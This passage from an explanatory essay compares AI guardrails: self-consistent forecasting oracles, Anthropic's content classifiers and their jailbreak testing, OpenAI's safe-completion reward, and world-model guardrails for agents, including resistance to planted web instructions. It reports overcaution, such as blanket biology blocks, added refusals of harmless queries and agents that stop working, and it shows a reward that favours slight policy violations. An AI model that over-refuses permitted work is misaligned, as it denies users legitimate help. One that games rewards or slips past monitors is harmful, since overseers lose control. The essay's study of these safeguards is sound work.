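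How much the rule would add to the 2026 design is less clear. Heitzig worries that a system with hidden preferences will pick the answer, but in that design the predictor doesn't pick. The symmetry that Bengio and colleagues want in training also covers swaps between self-consistent answers with equal prior probability, so such training couldn't favour either one. The remaining discretion lies mostly with the people who write the scaffold, and Heitzig's rule leaves them some too. In the worked version of the startup example, a refusal gives a 0.4 chance of success, and the founder finds a wide range unsettling, which moves the chance of success towards 0.4. The smallest set lies between 0.10 and 0.40, with gaps, and the even-handed set covers everything from 0.10 to 0.90. By Heitzig's formula, the startup's chance is about 22% if the oracle releases the smallest set and 41% if it releases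 the even-handed one. Heitzig calls the choice between them a real modelling decision.

The predictor could also influence the result through its estimates. Suppose it wrongly estimates that publishing {0.04} for the original bank would lead to a 0.60 chance of a run. The search then arrives at {0.04, 0.60}. Releasing that set causes a panic, a run follows 60% of the time, and the answer looks correct. The false estimate concerned an answer that nobody released, so no outcome contradicts it. A harm check would stop this particular error, because the predictor accurately estimates the effect of the set the scaffold is about to release.

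Choosing the safer forecast does as well as any other rule for the original bank, and better than all of them for the weaker one:

| What the scaffold does | Chance of a run, original bank | Chance of a run, weaker bank |
|---|---|---|
| Always withholds | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Releases the smallest set | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Releases the even-handed set | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Releases the smallest set if it passes the harm check | 0.02 | 0.12 |
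| Releases the self-consistent number with the lowest estimated harm | 0.02 | 0.06 |

For the weaker bank, adding a harm check to Heitzig's rule prevents the panic but gives up the chance to halve the risk. Heitzig would object that choosing by harm optimises an outside objective, which is the discretion the method is meant to remove. That objection is strong if the choice is hidden in a trained network, but weaker if it is written as a line of code such as "prefer fewer bank runs", because anyone with access can read and dispute that line.

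In a footnote to LawZero's overview, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest another rule that ignores consequences, which is to pick the self-consistent prediction that commits least about the future. If that means the one closest to 50%, the rule works in the petrol town, where it picks 20% over 98%. For either bank, it picks 0.60, and that prediction starts the run.

Choosing by estimated harm doesn't help the startup founder, because her possible forecasts are equally harmless if the listed harm is a weapon attack. A set suits her question better, since it shows that the outcome depends partly on what she and her investors believe. The scaffold could choose by estimated harm when the candidates differ in it, and otherwise report a set after checking the set for harm too.

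## Guardrail models in use, which judge content or forecast the effects of actions

The guardrails AI companies already use on their chatbots have a simpler task than the one in the proposals. They judge whether a text contains forbidden material, and don't estimate what would happen if somebody received it. Researchers have also built guardrails that forecast consequences, but these mostly judge the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a file, rather than what a model tells people.

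### Anthropic's content classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are guardrail models that screen conversations with Claude, Anthropic's answering model. They are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what Claude may write. In an example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules permit help with college chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals that the chemical weapons treaty restricts most tightly. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial conversations generated from the rules.

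In the first version, from 2025, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read Claude's reply. Together they cut the success rate of attempts to extract forbidden material from 86% to 4.4%. They also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and raised computing costs by an estimated 23.7%, a figure that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) bases on Anthropic's prices for the text that each classifier reads and writes.

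*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute and evaluates each reply together with its prompt. It first screens all traffic with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers inside Claude's network. Claude produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the system combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's score to decide whether to block the exchange.

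The system requires about 1% more computation. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, though a few of the flagged requests may have deserved a refusal. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system but found no single method that got all eight of their target questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

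Each training conversation has a label, which is 1 if it contains harmful content that calls for a refusal and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier therefore estimates

P(label = 1 | text),

while the 2026 Scientist AI guardrail needs P(H | do(answer = q)), the chance of a harmful event after a release. A label describes the text itself, so a model that believed its answers had no effects could still assign the right one. The contradiction between ignoring an answer's effects and estimating its harm doesn't arise, because the classifier never estimates effects. People did that in advance, when they decided which kinds of content were too dangerous to allow.

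The newer system is less separate from Claude than the old one because its probe reads Claude's internal states. If Claude fails to recognise a danger, those states may not reveal it. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate classifier seem to pick up different signals, which is a reason to combine them. Training the probe changes only the probe's weights, so it doesn't reward Claude for getting answers past the guardrail. Anthropic mentions a possible next step of building classifier signals into the way models generate responses, which would make the classifier and the model harder to keep separate.

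### The same content with different effects

A content classifier gives the same verdict on the same exchange, whoever will use the answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why this is a problem in biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. Instructions for either task could help a drug company or someone who wants to harm people.

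Anthropic responded by blocking almost all biology queries when it launched Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, and then narrowing the block. In August 2026, after rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, it reported about 85% fewer blocks on biology questions in its tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for much of their work. An average refusal rate over all traffic wouldn't show this, because most users never ask about virology.

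Although the classifier for biology was narrower, Anthropic reports in the system card for Fable 5.1 that it chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model had become better at it. Anthropic expects to keep blocking some harmless uses.

Anthropic handles differences between users outside the classifier. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos. Checking applicants is a rough substitute for forecasting what they will do with each answer.

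When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets an answer from Opus 5, a model with less knowledge of biology. The harm of releasing Fable's answer is therefore the harm it adds over Opus's answer. Comparing it with no answer would overstate the harm. Anthropic does make this kind of comparison, but for the model as a whole. Its assessments found that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities that were not available anywhere else.

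A classifier that blocks all weapons content doesn't reveal which weapon recipes work. But it would pass a forecast about a bank such as "There is a 60% chance of a run this week", which contains no forbidden material, even if publishing it caused the run. A rule against all forecasts about banks would block that forecast, but it would also block a reassuring one that would halve the risk.

### OpenAI's safe completions

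OpenAI also trains the answering model itself to limit the harm its output could do. Before August 2025, it mainly trained models to decide from a request whether to comply or refuse. For GPT-5, it used a method that judges the reply instead, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). The model can answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest an alternative.

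During reinforcement learning, each reply to a safety-related prompt receives the reward

r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s is how well it follows OpenAI's content policy, both from 0 to 1. A serious violation makes s zero, and so the whole reward. Minor violations cost less. Suppose a detailed reply has h = 1 and s = 0.7, while a general overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The detailed reply earns 0.7 and the overview 0.6, so training favours the reply that breaks the policy slightly. The formula trades safety against helpfulness in borderline cases, even though the stated aim is strict adherence to the policy.

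For requests about wrongdoing, the policy's test is whether a reply would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". This is close to a question about effects, since it compares what would happen with the reply to what would happen without it. But nobody observes what users do next. The grading model receives only the prompt and the reply, and it judges features such as step-by-step guidance or help with troubleshooting.

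Safe-completion training arguably breaks the ban that Bengio and colleagues place on rewarding predicted effects, since a model gets more reward for replies that a grader expects to be less useful to criminals. OpenAI never required GPT-5 to answer as though nobody would read the reply, so there is no contradiction, but the training does give up the first of the two safety features. A general overview can be a good replacement for dangerous instructions, but a model that forecasts harm should not replace an honest estimate with a reassuring one.

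Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's reasoning version was safer than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, by 9 percentage points on requests that could be innocent or harmful and by 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so better evidence comes from two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the two were equally safe, but the one trained on safe completions was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

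The researchers also had a model rate how harmful the unsafe replies were, without showing it the policy. The rating combined how bad the harm could be with how likely it was, making it the closest thing in the study to a harm forecast. Among unsafe replies about biological risks, the model rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The researchers did not use these ratings in the reward and had no outcomes to check them against.

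### Forecasting what an agent's action will do

Agents change files and accounts directly, so their guardrails have to judge actions instead of text, as *DreamGuard* (2026) points out. Some of the harm from these actions comes later. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that upgrades Python on a computer to get a project running. The upgrade seems harmless, but other essential software depends on the old version, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the whole system.

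One guardrail uses a language model as a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action. Before each step, the model receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety rules. It then predicts the next screen and the longer-term effect on the task, and lists the rules the action would break. An ordinary program turns that list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its action and plan.

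Chen and colleagues tested this on an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. HarmonyGuard, their main baseline, also checks actions against rules and suggests corrections, but it judges only the current situation. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks, and WASP tests whether web agents resist malicious instructions planted on websites.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm, rules followed | OS-Harm, tasks completed | WASP, rules followed | WASP, tasks completed |
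|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| World-model guardrail | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These results are good, but they are weak evidence that forecasting distant consequences produced them. The researchers class every attack in WASP as a short-term risk. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent with no guardrail already followed the rules 93.2% of the time (41 of 44 tasks, inferred from the percentages). A general safety instruction with no forecasting raised this to 100%, but the agent then completed only 2.3% of those tasks, and an agent that does almost nothing has few chances to break rules.

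In a more direct comparison, several guardrails labeled individual steps from WASP as safe or unsafe. The world-model guardrail was right 90.6% of the time and wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe steps. The gpt-oss-safeguard-20b model, which classifies text according to written rules, was right 89.4% of the time and wrongly flagged 2.5% of safe steps. Forecasting had little advantage over classification, at least for immediate dangers.

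The guardrail predicts what will happen if the agent carries out the action, and compares the risk with a fixed threshold. The forecast doesn't use the guardrail's own verdict as an input. Like the Bayesian harm bound, the guardrail judges another system's actions, so it avoids the contradiction of estimating an answer's harm while assuming answers have no effects, but it doesn't count any harm from blocking those actions.

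### When the forecast is not what makes the agent safer

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* reports less favourable results with newer models. It compares agents with no forecasts, agents that could ask for a forecast but were free to ignore it, and agents whose actions had to pass a forecast-based check. In the main comparison, the same model served as agent and forecaster. The table shows the results with the compulsory check. The first two columns of results are scores out of 100 on digital office tasks, and the last is the share of simulated household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

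| Model | Safety score, without and with the check | Completion score, without and with the check | Household tasks completed safely, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 85.1 | 83.6, 82.4 | 23.0%, 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2 | 20.4%, 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 74.5 | 85.7, 77.3 | 28.3%, 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 78.3 | 89.8, 85.2 | 27.5%, 26.0% |

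The check made all four models safer on the office tasks, but only Gemini improved on the household ones. It also made the models process about six times as much text on the office tasks and three times as much on the household tasks. Anthropic's classifiers, by comparison, increase computation by about 1%.

The researchers then replaced the forecasts given to Qwen with irrelevant text. The safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. Much of the apparent safety benefit could therefore come from interrupting the agent, whatever the forecast contains. Anyone testing a Scientist AI guardrail would need a similar control, because a low rate of harm doesn't by itself show that the guardrail predicted anything.

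Accurate forecasts did not solve the problem. In another version, the guardrail ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and observed the result, but Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. An action can be safe in itself and still be followed by unsafe ones.

In a separate test on recorded runs, seven models forecast risks up to six actions ahead. Several missed many more of the risky actions beyond the first step, even when their overall accuracy barely changed. Most actions were safe, so a model could score well while missing the dangerous ones. Forecasting an attack that comes weeks after someone reads a recipe is probably harder than forecasting an agent's sixth action.

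These guardrails also leave out some effects of their own verdicts. If a guardrail blocks an action, its feedback becomes part of the context for its next forecast, so it can take past verdicts into account. But it doesn't predict how the agent will react to the verdict it is about to give. In one recorded run, the agent received a forecast of zero risk and went ahead without further checks, much like the hospital staff who stopped watching the server.

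The agent experiments are still the closest available evidence on whether a model can forecast harm well enough to act as a guardrail. They involve ordinary language models, not predictors trained towards a posterior, so poor forecasts don't refute the Scientist AI design. Better forecasts wouldn't confirm that it could predict how people respond to answers, because researchers can try an action on a copy of a computer and record what happens, but they can't test an answer on a copy of a bank's depositors.
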